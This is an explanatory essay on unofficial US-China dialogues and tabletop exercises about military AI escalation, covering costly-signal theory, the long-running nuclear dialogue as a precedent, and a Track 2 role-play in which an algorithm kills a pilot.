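# Track 1.5 dialogues and tabletop exercises on AI escalation: what they have achieved and what they show about signalling

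## Unofficial dialogues, tabletop exercises and costly signals

Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues are unofficial meetings where people from rival or allied states discuss problems that their governments find hard to raise officially. Artificial intelligence has been one of those problems since about 2018. The worry is that a military AI system could turn a crisis into a war, for example by firing on something nobody told it to attack, or that one country's lead in the most capable ("frontier") models could frighten another into striking first. Participants include former generals and diplomats, scholars, AI researchers and occasionally serving officials. Some also use tabletop exercises and wargames to play through invented crises and find out how each side would interpret the other's actions. Much of their debate is about signals, which are statements or acts by which one party tries to show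 another what it intends or how far it will go.

### Who attends and who can deny what

Diplomats number the tracks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes Track 1.5 as dialogue in which serving officials join non-governmental experts but take part in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 has no serving officials, though many of its participants are former officials. Fraser (2012) writes in *Track Two Diplomacy* that the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track 2" in 1981, and that some scholars also speak of Track 1.5 when private citizens arrive with something close to instructions from their governments. Under that looser usage, almost any well-connected meeting could be called Track 1.5. Many AI meetings use the label even though no serving officials attend, which strictly makes them Track 2.

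The delegation that USIP led to Beijing in June 2013 was a clear case of Track 1.5. It included a former national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, and a former chief of naval operations, Gary Roughead, as well as people then working at the Pentagon and the State Department. A China-US dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, which had AI on its agenda, also qualifies, at least on the Chinese side. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies among the participants, with the Asia Society among the Americans.

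The type of meeting determines what participants and their governments can later deny. A minister at a Track 1 meeting speaks for the government and cannot easily retract what they say. An official at a Track 1.5 meeting can say that a remark was personal. After a Track 2 meeting, the government can truthfully say that it did not take part. Many Track 2 workshops also follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not say who said it.

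Governments use this deniability. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by a charity adviser that has recommended grants to several such dialogues, describes the "trial balloon", in which officials in one state ask a Track 2 participant to float an idea. If the other side hates it, no official has proposed anything. But if the speaker can disown a statement without consequences, the listener has little reason to rely on it.

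These dialogues matter little unless what is said reaches people with authority, a step practitioners call "transfer". Participants pass it on through confidential briefings, memos, op-eds and informal conversations. One former official told DefenseScoop (2024) about debriefing old colleagues over a beer. The official also assumed that someone on the Chinese side was there to collect information, and didn't mind, because a report through intelligence channels would travel faster. Since both sides expect participants to brief their governments, Founders Pledge calls the border between Track 2 and Track 1.5 fuzzy. Organisers also told its researcher that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely in the bar. Seating also shows who defers to whom, and whether the eminent safety scientist is listened to or ignored.

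Ryan Hass of Brookings, a Washington think tank, said in July 2026 that he had heard scepticism about Track 2 dialogues both in government and since leaving it. The usual counterexample comes from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met from 1957. American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests, and Soviet participants disliked the idea. Pugwash scientists proposed sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes", instead. Nobody used the boxes, but the proposal helped to break the deadlock in the talks that produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt estimated that mediation on several tracks was 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. Founders Pledge rightly treats that as weak evidence, because unofficial mediators choose which conflicts to enter and may well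 choose those that are easier to resolve.

AI dialogues also carry their own risk of leaks. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) worry that participants might pass on know-how, since some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful, or reveal how capable their country's systems are when their government would rather keep a rival uncertain. The topics they consider lower-risk include good practice for developers, methods of evaluation and "red lines" that no developer should cross. These are worth discussing, but they avoid the question of what the other side's systems can do, which is what a government would most want to know in a crisis.

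### How a tabletop exercise runs

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants take roles and say how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. People run these exercises because real cases are lacking. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, wanted to know how new surveillance technology might affect a crisis between nuclear powers. *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* explains that real-world evidence was scarce or out of date, so CSIS researchers invented two regional crises and asked policymakers and technical experts how they would respond. There is, if anything, even less evidence about AI in a crisis.

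Suppose a think tank wants to know how two governments would handle an incident caused by a sea drone. The organisers write a scenario with two navies (Blue and Red), a disputed strait, and a Blue patrol boat that steers itself. One player leads Blue's government, another runs its navy, and a third represents the company that built the boat's software. Red's team has similar roles. A facilitator reads out the opening situation, in which the boat has entered waters that Red claims. Each team discusses it and declares its move, which covers what it would order, announce publicly and tell the other side privately.

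The organisers then introduce an inject, which is new information that forces a decision. A video has appeared online that seems to show the boat opening fire. Nobody knows whether it is real, and Red's president speaks on television in twenty minutes. The teams move again. Organisers often deliver injects as situation reports (SITREPs), a format that ISIS Malaysia (2026), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, used in an exercise on AI in Southeast Asia.

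After two or three rounds, everyone drops their roles for the debrief, which provides most of the exercise's value. Blue's players explain that they recalled the boat in round one as a clear gesture of restraint, and Red's players say they saw it leave but assumed it needed fuel.

A wargame differs in that opposing teams' moves affect one another, under set rules or an umpire. If Blue jams Red's radar, Red begins its next turn without radar. In a tabletop exercise, the next scripted development may arrive whatever the players have just said. In practice people use the labels loosely, and many events fall in between. CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, on the war in Ukraine, describes a crisis simulation in three rounds. American and NATO players looked for the option most likely to keep the war inside Ukraine, while Russian players looked for the one most likely to stop Western arms supplies. Everyone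 chose from a fixed menu and rated each choice for bargaining advantage and risk of escalation. A fixed menu lets researchers compare groups. But no format can reproduce the fear a government might feel, and a menu also rules out the odd improvised moves that fear might prompt.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

An escalation threshold is the point at which a party treats an act as a new and more serious stage of conflict. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a rival's threshold, for example by ordering an AI-assisted cyberattack on the rival's early-warning network and accepting that the rival will see it as a step towards war.

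Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the sender does not expect it to cross the other side's threshold. For example, a navy might send a swarm of autonomous drones to follow a submarine and consider this routine surveillance. If the submarine carries part of the rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival may see the tracking as preparation for a disarming strike.

Accidental escalation results from an act that no authority intended, such as a targeting system misclassifying an aircraft and firing without an order. Participants in one dialogue have worked through such a case, in which an algorithm kills a pilot.

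Some writers draw these distinctions differently. In August 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on AI and international security. The proceedings use "inadvertent escalation" for cases where leaders or operators make matters worse by using AI inappropriately, and "unintentional conflict" for cases where nobody can predict the algorithm well enough for states to signal clearly.

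Real events are also hard to classify. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians, after its Aegis weapon system wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The captain meant to fire, but not at an airliner. Shoker and colleagues add that the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis over his own judgement. They also note that Aegis eventually corrected its error, but by then its operators had settled on the first identification.

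Blaming an incident on an AI malfunction may provoke the other side rather than calm it. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate over an error, such as a mistaken shoot-down, when an AI-directed system makes it than when a human does. They seem to be motivated partly by a wish to punish the rival for handing a lethal decision to a machine.

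AI might also cause escalation without malfunctioning. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from March 2026, lists miscalculation by machines, the speed of AI-enabled warfare, and the loss of "firebreaks", the points at which a human would otherwise have paused. Horowitz's one fairly optimistic point is that nuclear states that feel sure they could strike back after an attack seem less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

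### Four kinds of costly signal

A government does little to convince a rival that it means what it says by simply saying so, because a liar could make the same statement just as easily. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is one that an insincere sender would avoid, because sending it or later going back on it would do the sender too much harm.

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguish four kinds of cost.

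| Kind | When the sender pays | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting tools for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but later conduct can win some of it back | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

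The scheme comes from the political scientist Quek, whose own examples are more concrete. When a state promises to defend an ally and builds a military base in the ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. When a state threatens war and builds bomb shelters for its civilians, the shelters are a reducible cost, because their usefulness offsets some of the expense if war comes. The AI case presumably works similarly. A military that pays for models whose reasoning its engineers can inspect recovers some of the expense through fewer failures, provided it really means to keep the systems under control.

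CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands exactly but fits sunk costs rather badly, since the money is gone whether or not the sender keeps its word. A sunk cost can still reveal something about a sender who was willing to incur it. Many acts both tie hands and sink costs. In a standard example from James Fearon, the political scientist behind much of this theory, a state that mobilises its troops spends money immediately and also changes what it stands to gain from fighting.

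### When a signal separates the honest from the dishonest

The condition for credibility is short enough to write down. Let B be what the sender gains if the receiver believes the signal. The signal costs a sincere sender c₁ and an insincere sender c₂. It separates the two types if

c₁ ≤ B < c₂

When only a sincere sender finds a signal worth sending, a receiver who sees it knows the sender is sincere.

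An example with invented numbers shows how a costly signal works. Blue says that it will keep its autonomous weapons under strict testing, and being believed is worth 10 to Blue because Red will then call off an expensive build-up. A sincere Blue would lose only 4 by running the promised testing programme, since it wanted most of those tests anyway. An insincere Blue, which had planned to rush the weapons into service, would lose 15. Signalling would therefore leave a sincere Blue 6 ahead and an insincere Blue 5 behind, so only a sincere Blue would do it. If Red initially thought Blue was equally likely to be sincere or insincere, the signal would convince Red that Blue was sincere.

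The programme works as a signal because its cost differs between the two types, not because it is expensive. If it cost both types 9, both would choose it and Red would learn nothing, and if it cost both 12, neither would choose it. Yoder (2026) makes the same point in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, writing that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not cost the honest one anything.

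A signal can therefore fail if something lowers its cost for insincere senders. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) examines how AI could do this. If AI lowers a high-cost sender's cost to that of a low-cost sender, the act no longer distinguishes them. If AI halves both costs, the act can still distinguish them, but only when the stakes are smaller. In the Blue and Red example, the costs would fall to 2 and 7.5. The signal would still separate the types when being believed is worth 5, but not when it is worth 10, because the insincere sender would then gain 2.5 by sending it.

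All of this assumes that Red can see the cost. Suppose instead that Red cannot inspect the testing programme and sees only a press release about it. An insincere Blue can put out the same press release for 1 and gain 9. Red knows this, so it leaves its odds at even whatever Blue announces. The signal has become cheap talk, even though a sincere Blue has spent 4 on it. Since the spending didn't change Red's mind, a sincere Blue may not repeat it next time.

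Inspection can deter faking, but it has to be reliable. If Red exposes the fake with probability p, and Blue then loses only the benefit of being believed, Blue's average gain from faking is 10(1 − p) − 1, which is positive until p reaches 0.9. A further penalty for getting caught would lower that threshold.

The United States gave up something real when the Nixon administration renounced biological weapons and signed the treaty banning them, but Soviet decision-makers could not see that it had and apparently suspected a trick. Founders Pledge recounts that Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet programme, said he had taken the continuing defensive work at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland, as evidence of a larger offensive effort. The Soviet Union went on to run the biggest biological weapons programme in history.

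AI looks worse in this respect than most weapons, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not what its software can do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a government seeking to prove that its AI poses no threat must show both that the systems its rival knows about are harmless and that there are no others. The tools for checking the first are immature, and checking the second might require tracking much of the country's computing power. A government that opened everything to inspectors would also make the very disclosures that worry Guest and Williams. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage expects developers and militaries that cannot show they are unthreatening to cut more corners on safety for fear of losing out to others.

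### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one

Scholars developed most of the theory of costly signals by studying threats. In a typical application to AI, a framework published by NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, uses tying hands and sinking costs to work out how the United States and China might deter each other in the Indo-Pacific. AI dialogues, by contrast, are mostly meant to help each side convince the other that it is not about to attack.

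Yoder argues that rising states find it systematically harder to signal friendly intentions than to make credible threats. This is partly because a rising state behaves well while it is weak, whether or not it is friendly, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how it will behave later. A threat is better evidence, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing when it is stronger. Yoder gives the example of China, which cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s. American observers knew that a hostile China would have cooperated too.

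Second, a leader who publicly vows to defend an island loses nothing by the vow if it is sincere, so c₁ is zero. But a state that wants to look peaceful usually has to give up something useful, such as weapons it would like to have against third parties. If that pushes c₁ above B, even a peaceful state stays silent, and its silence looks suspicious.

Yoder's third reason is ambiguity about motive. Receivers often cannot tell whether a friendly gesture concerns an issue that matters a great deal to them or one that hardly matters, and a hostile sender would want them to assume it matters a great deal.

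Public promises are also a weak tool for reassurance. Voters punish leaders who back down from a threat, but Yoder cites experiments in which they punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to an adversary, or not at all. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the penalty for breaking an assurance can make it credible.

In a real crisis, a government has to threaten and reassure at the same time. Thomas Schelling argued that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if it also implies "and if you do, I won't". A state that warns a rival to stay away from its drones must also persuade the rival that staying away will keep it safe.

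Patell and Guest press the objections furthest because they take the hardest case, in which the United States is about to acquire a "decisive strategic advantage". This means AI so powerful that the country could get its way with any other indefinitely. They doubt that this is certain or even possible, but a rival might attack first if it feared such an advantage. The question is whether Washington could credibly promise restraint.

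Two problems recur in their answer. The power shift problem is that any cost that looks large today may look trivial next to what the winner could take. The type shift problem is that leaders are replaced and may also be changed by power, so an honest promise from one government only loosely binds the next.

Sunk and installment costs work poorly as signals under these conditions. An aggressive government gains more from being left alone than a restrained one does, so it will willingly bear the same costs and wait. In the formula, B is no longer the same for both types. If the costs stay at 4 and 15 but being believed is worth 20 to the insincere sender, the signal fails.

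Tying hands fails for a related reason, since a state that dominates everyone has little reason to worry about its reputation. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States might place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But the assets would have to be enormous, and no state has much experience with such an arrangement.

This argument is strong when the prize is world-changing. It applies less to an incident with a patrol boat, where the gains from cheating are limited and the same two navies will soon meet again. Patell and Guest also qualify it for a rival who is unsure what American AI can do or what Washington wants, because a modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack. They see a role for diplomacy, including Track 2. They consider private assurances cheap talk, but say regular meetings renew them as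 governments change, give states somewhere to negotiate costlier commitments, and let the sender find out whether anyone believes it.

### The case for rehearsing signals with rivals

That last use is close to what CSET proposes. A government can choose what it gives up to send a signal but can't control how the other side interprets it, and the easiest way to find out is to ask before a crisis. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that policymakers include costly signals in scenario planning and tabletop exercises "with allies and competitor nations". The full brief also recommends focused dialogues, in the hope that participants will clarify their assumptions and reach a shared understanding of how to communicate in a crisis. In practice, the Blue team would choose a signal, the Red team would write down what they took it to mean, and both would compare notes in the debrief.

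The OpenAI-Berkeley workshop reached a similar view when it considered confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, that lower the risk of misreading without limiting anyone's weapons. Shoker and colleagues include tabletop exercises between competitors, for instance in Track 2 dialogues, among these measures. They expect such exercises to improve each side's understanding of the other's intentions and to reveal risks nobody had considered. They suggest that existing organisations could host them, such as NATO's cyber defence centre, whose Locked Shields exercise drew more than two thousand experts from thirty-two countries in 2022.

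Both proposals are plausible, but neither came with results from an exercise between rivals. Players who know that the other team will brief its government have a strong incentive to perform, and may show more resolve or more restraint than their own government would. Shoker and colleagues concede that even a simulation can be difficult to organise where trust is low, although low trust is the reason for holding one.

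### Five assumptions about signals

A government that sends a signal in an AI crisis relies on five uncertain assumptions. Any dialogue or exercise can fairly be judged by which of these it tested and whether the participants came away with a shared norm, a shared vocabulary or neither.

1. The sender intended the act. People tend to see intention even where there is none, as Just Security notes, and automation makes it harder to say who decided what. If a drone crosses a line because of a software fault, the rival may read a message that nobody wrote.

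2. The receiver notices it as a signal. Officials tend to think their messages clearer than they are. Founders Pledge quotes a RAND report which found American and Chinese officials regularly frustrated that the other side had missed a "simple and clear message", and inclined to blame hostility when the reply was a bad one.

3. Both sides judge its cost alike. CSET warns that companies may reckon costs differently from governments, and differently from firms in other countries. A pause in testing that looks like a painful sacrifice in Washington may look like a scheduling decision in Beijing.

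4. Both sides place the escalation threshold at the same point. This is hard when they do not share definitions. American participants in one Track 2 dialogue needed some time to grasp that their Chinese counterparts defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, one of them told DefenseScoop.

5. An explanation will arrive in time, and the receiver will believe it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's military declined a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. An incident channel, meaning an agreed line and procedure for telling another government about a serious AI malfunction or misuse, would help only if somebody picked up. Belief is a separate hurdle now that fakes are easy to make: in March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender.

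## The US-China nuclear dialogue as a precedent

Americans and Chinese held a long unofficial dialogue about nuclear weapons before anyone held one about AI. The "China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics" dialogue began in 2004 and had met 22 times by 2019, half of them in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, spent about $5 million on it. In 2020, people who had attended many of the meetings published two frank assessments of the results. No AI dialogue has yet received a similar assessment.

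*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) presents the view from Pacific Forum, the Honolulu think tank that ran much of the series. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) collects essays by two American and two Chinese contributors for the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Both are insiders' accounts, since David Santoro co-organised the dialogue and Brad Roberts worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon while it was going on. The agency that paid for the meetings also paid for Santoro and Gromoll's paper. Because of these ties, the criticisms in both publications deserve more weight than the praise.

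### Who came, and how long it took them to talk

Official contact on nuclear matters had a poor record. American allegations of Chinese spying ended exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories in the late 1990s, and a 1997 summit agreement to start a high-level nuclear dialogue came to nothing. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary in the dialogue's early years, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. Roberts recalls that the dialogue began with no clearly defined objectives beyond that, whereas Santoro and Gromoll say the Americans mainly wanted to prepare the way for official talks.

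The label "Track 1.5" was used loosely at first. CSIS's *Conference on U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2006) already used it for that year's Beijing round, but Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, describes the early rounds as closer to Track 2 because so few officials came. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general writing in Roberts's collection, says the Beijing meetings were upgraded to Track 1.5 in 2009. By then attendance was growing from 29 people to more than 80, including serving officers, diplomats, weapons scientists and retired American four-star commanders. The Hawaii meetings were smaller and spent more time on concepts.

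The Americans most wanted to meet officers from the Second Artillery (now the Rocket Force), which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, but these officers stayed away from the first few rounds. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, argued in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2011) that they stayed away because of inexperience rather than secrecy, since China's nuclear weapons scientists had equally sensitive secrets and had attended international dialogues for years. The officers' later conduct fits this explanation. From about 2009 they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, but later they moved to the table and presented papers. Pacific Forum (2019) reports that a major general from the Second Artillery was "very interactive throughout the dialogue" at the November 2011 round.

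Santoro and Gromoll estimate that trust took three to five years to build. Early on, Chinese participants read out prepared talking points, especially about Taiwan. By the late 2000s they were disagreeing with one another in front of American participants. In 2008 the Americans learned that Beijing had held a high-level review of whether to keep its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

### What each side had misread

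Some basic words meant different things to the two sides. When Americans spoke of wanting to "strengthen deterrence", the Chinese looked alarmed, because to them the term suggested blackmail. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or to start an arms race. The Chinese took it to mean the wider balance of power, and wondered whether Washington was proposing to freeze that balance before China could rise further. Santoro and Gromoll say that it took four to five years to reach a common understanding of such basics, but in 2020 the two sides still had no agreed definition of strategic stability.

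A misunderstanding about missile defence was harder to resolve. Washington tried to reassure Beijing by saying that its defences were not meant to stop the large-scale strike that China or Russia could launch. Chinese analysts replied that China planned no such strike. Under its no-first-use policy, China would fire only after absorbing an attack, and even a limited defence might stop the few missiles it had left. Roberts found that American messages about deterrence generally got through but these assurances did not, which fits Yoder's argument that reassuring is harder than threatening.

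Perhaps the most dangerous misreading concerned satellites. Chinese participants reasoned that American forces depended so heavily on satellites that destroying the satellites quickly would make Washington back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might in some circumstances even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed not to believe them. The dialogue revealed that the two sides had very different thresholds for escalation.

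Discussion of Taiwan revealed a similar problem. Each side thought that the other would have to make the decision to escalate. Each also thought that it had more at stake and that this made its threats more credible.

Identifying a danger in the dialogue did not always reduce it. The Americans worried that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles close together, so that a strike on the conventional ones might hit nuclear ones by mistake and look like an attempt to disarm China. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2014) records that the Chinese at that year's Hawaii round were surprised by how much this worried the Americans and flatly denied mixing the two. According to Roberts, when the Americans raised the issue during the dialogue's last phase, they were told that their concern had made China more confident in its decision to put the missiles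 together. Presumably the arrangement was attractive because it could make an enemy hesitate. AI dialogues carry the same risk, because a government that learns which of its systems most frighten a rival may decide to keep them.

### Rehearsing a nuclear crisis

The Chinese side at first vetoed any discussion of escalation, arguing that nobody could control a nuclear war and so there was little point in studying how to manage its stages. The two sides eventually agreed to hold tabletop exercises about fictitious countries, or about other nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan. Role-play and smaller groups helped the Chinese participants speak more freely, and the exercises led to a rare discussion of how putting nuclear forces on alert might tempt the other side to strike first. But Santoro and Gromoll found the Chinese more withdrawn on this subject than on others.

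Scenarios about real countries were harder. In an exercise on the collapse of North Korea, the players representing China's leaders were asked what they would do at a critical moment, and they asked what the United States would recommend. The Americans reminded them that China had to speak for China. The Americans learned far more from the private explanation the Chinese gave later than from this move in the game. The Chinese said there would be trouble if North Korea learned they had discussed its collapse with Americans, and that any American intervention would need limited aims, as in the Gulf War of 1991, and must not seek regime change.

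The 2014 Hawaii round came closest to testing signals directly. A Chinese participant listed steps that China might take to resist coercion in a crisis, including raising the alert level of its nuclear forces, test-firing missiles and announcing nuclear targets. American participants said these steps might look provocative and lead to inadvertent escalation, while the Chinese denied that they were escalatory at all. Glosny and colleagues thought the exchange made an older proposal more important: listing the signals each side might send in a crisis so that the other would recognise them.

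Participants in Hawaii also tested a possible norm. In a draft joint statement, both governments would acknowledge that conventional attacks on nuclear systems could justify nuclear retaliation, and promise not to make such attacks. The Americans feared that this would encourage China to mix its nuclear and conventional forces, because the nuclear forces would then protect the conventional ones. The Chinese feared that it would undermine their no-first-use policy by accepting a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. The participants dropped the promise and agreed only on a proposal that both sides acknowledge the escalation risk of attacking each other's nuclear systems.

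### Why official talks never followed

Beijing usually answered American requests for an official dialogue by saying that it would come "when the conditions are ripe", but did not specify the conditions. The Chinese expected the Americans to press them for details of their much smaller arsenal. They preferred to keep those details vague because an enemy unsure how many missiles China had could not be confident of destroying them all. They also did not want nuclear weapons to become central to the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow.

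Chinese participants then began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 meetings were working so well. The United States tried to push China into official talks by reserving a detailed briefing on its 2010 nuclear policy review for an official meeting, but China declined the offer. Santoro and Gromoll assume the Chinese expected to get the information elsewhere.

The one brief exception was an experts' seminar on nuclear issues that the two defence ministries held at the Pentagon in April 2008. Yao recounts that the follow-up did not go ahead because of a general suspension of military exchanges after an American arms sale to Taiwan.

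By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly favoured an official dialogue. Roberts reports that the Party leadership rejected the seemingly unanimous advice of its own experts. This is a serious limit on the theory of "transfer", since even well-connected participants who agree with one another can fail to persuade anyone in power.

The Americans had warned for years that they might end the dialogue if it did not lead to official talks. China did not host the Beijing rounds due in 2018 and 2019, its delegations became less senior, and no Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii in 2019. The Pentagon agency then withdrew its support. Roberts says one reason was a belief that Washington had to carry out its threat or accept Track 1.5 as a permanent substitute for official talks. The withdrawal was a kind of costly signal, but by the end of 2020 it had not led Beijing to enter official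 talks.

Yao gives a different account of how the dialogue ended, in which the Chinese postponed the 2018 round because of new American sanctions on the Chinese military's armaments department and its head. Visas became harder to get, and several Chinese participants faced harassment at American airports. At a workshop that Roberts convened in September 2020, Chinese experts argued that an unrealistic American wish for official talks had hindered a dialogue that benefited both sides.

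The Chinese complaint is partly justified, since Washington closed almost its only channel for discussing nuclear issues with China because it had not led to official talks. But the Americans also had a point. As Pacific Forum wrote in a policy brief, unofficial meetings can explore the issues, but only governments can give the reassurances that both sides want.

### Crisis simulations without official progress

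The gap extended beyond nuclear weapons. Michael Swaine, a China specialist, described years of unofficial crisis simulations in an essay for USIP, written during China's suspension of military talks over Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan. In these simulations, American and Chinese civilians and military people looked for causes of escalation and ways to limit it. The two governments, meanwhile, had produced little beyond communication lines and non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

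According to Swaine, officials come to official talks to defend existing policy, and the Chinese system in particular gives officials little reason to speculate about alternatives. He adds that the talks are mostly military, although civilian leaders would make the most important decisions in a serious crisis.

The two governments also disagree about how to deal with crises. Washington wants crisis management, meaning procedures that stop an incident from getting worse. Beijing suspects that such procedures would let the United States continue the behaviour that causes crises, so it prefers crisis prevention, which largely means changes in American policy. The Americans see that as a trap. On this account, a hotline that Washington regards as a safety measure looks to Beijing like permission to continue that behaviour, which may help explain why China's military declined Austin's call in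 February 2023. More simulations would not settle this disagreement. Swaine proposes civilian-led talks about reassurance and avoiding conflict, with unofficial participants who have close links to the authorities and adapt their work to official needs.

### Three tests of success

The best evidence that a dialogue has improved understanding is a specific misreading that participants can name and say they corrected. The nuclear dialogue meets this test, since Yao says that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Wheeler calls the gains in American knowledge of China's nuclear plans "modest and slow", and newcomers repeatedly had to be brought up to date. Participants in AI dialogues have had less time to learn, since even the longest-running one, between Brookings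 and Tsinghua University, started only in 2019.

Organisers of the dialogue briefed both governments, and Roberts says the meetings helped newly appointed officials learn the subject quickly. But by 2009 the participants had compiled a substantial list of misperceptions and found that leaders seemed uninterested in correcting them. Roberts is equally critical of his own side, the United States, which did not revise its assurances on missile defence and never answered China's question about whether it accepted that each country would remain vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons.

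Changes in behaviour are the hardest to establish, because a government may have changed course for other reasons, and there is no record of crises that the dialogue may have prevented. Neither assessment identifies a weapon that either government gave up, or a crisis that it handled differently, because of the dialogue. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, writes in Roberts's collection that nearly two decades of talks did too little to stop the slide towards confrontation. Roberts says that the dialogue exceeded expectations. The two verdicts are compatible, because Roberts is mostly judging what the participants learned and Dunn is judging what their governments did.

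## A scenario in which an algorithm kills a pilot

In May 2024, in the same week that American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva, academics and former officials from the two countries met in Thailand to discuss the subject in more depth. Their series of meetings had included AI for about six years. Two American participants spoke to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who spoke anonymously. They said the discussions had moved from broad principles to detailed testing standards, partly because of a role-play in which a weapon kills a foreign pilot and its owner blames the algorithm.

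### Who convened the talks

DefenseScoop did not name the organisers. The most likely organiser is INHR, an NGO based in Geneva. *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), an INHR flyer for a public event, dates the start of INHR's own multilateral dialogue to 2018. According to the Americans, one of the experts also first suggested AI as a topic around 2018.

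A white paper provides stronger evidence. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise standards for testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) reports that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a paper on that subject in December, after nearly two years of Track 2 discussion, and refers readers to INHR for the full text. The summary does not mention Thailand, but it is unlikely that two separate groups of Americans and Chinese finished the same work in the same year.

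The role of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is less clear. It published the summary, and Shanahan is one of its adjunct fellows, but it may not have convened anything. An earlier phase probably had a different host, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation that brought together Chinese, American and other experts to draft a code of conduct. The Chinese host, if there was one, is unidentified, but INHR's flyer names one Chinese participant in its dialogue, Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor at China's National Defense University.

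The label "US-China" is also a simplification, because there was a third delegation. Its members came from Europe and Latin America for the code of conduct, and from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere for the later meetings. CNAS mentions Russians at earlier meetings but not among the experts who completed the white paper.

CNAS calls the process "academic-to-academic", so Track 2 is the right label. But the Americans met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before going to Thailand, and planned to meet them again afterwards.

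### Definitions, a code of conduct and error rates

When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan says the two sides did not grasp how far their definitions differed until both had put them in writing.

Translation was part of the problem. Where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word translated as "platform". In military English, a platform is usually the vehicle that carries a weapon, such as a ship or an aircraft, while a system can also include software and data links. A ban on "fully autonomous platforms" would cover a drone that picks its own targets, but perhaps not a program on a distant server that picks targets for an ordinary drone. The two delegations could agree to the same sentence but understand it to cover different weapons. Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua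 dialogue have since written glossaries to address such problems.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is the code that best fits Shanahan's description. It took two years of consultation, and some participants in the consultation had attended United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. The organisers wanted a discreet process in which experts could depart from their countries' public positions, and they wanted to hold it before AI weapons became too common to limit. The experts agreed that restrictions like those in the draft might make accidents and escalation less likely.

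The anonymous official told DefenseScoop that, during a discussion of acceptable error rates at the talks, a Chinese participant proposed "a 75% safety level". The Americans asked if he was really content with a 25% risk of an accident. "Yeah, what's the cost of that? One dead American?" he replied. The official thought the participant might have been joking.

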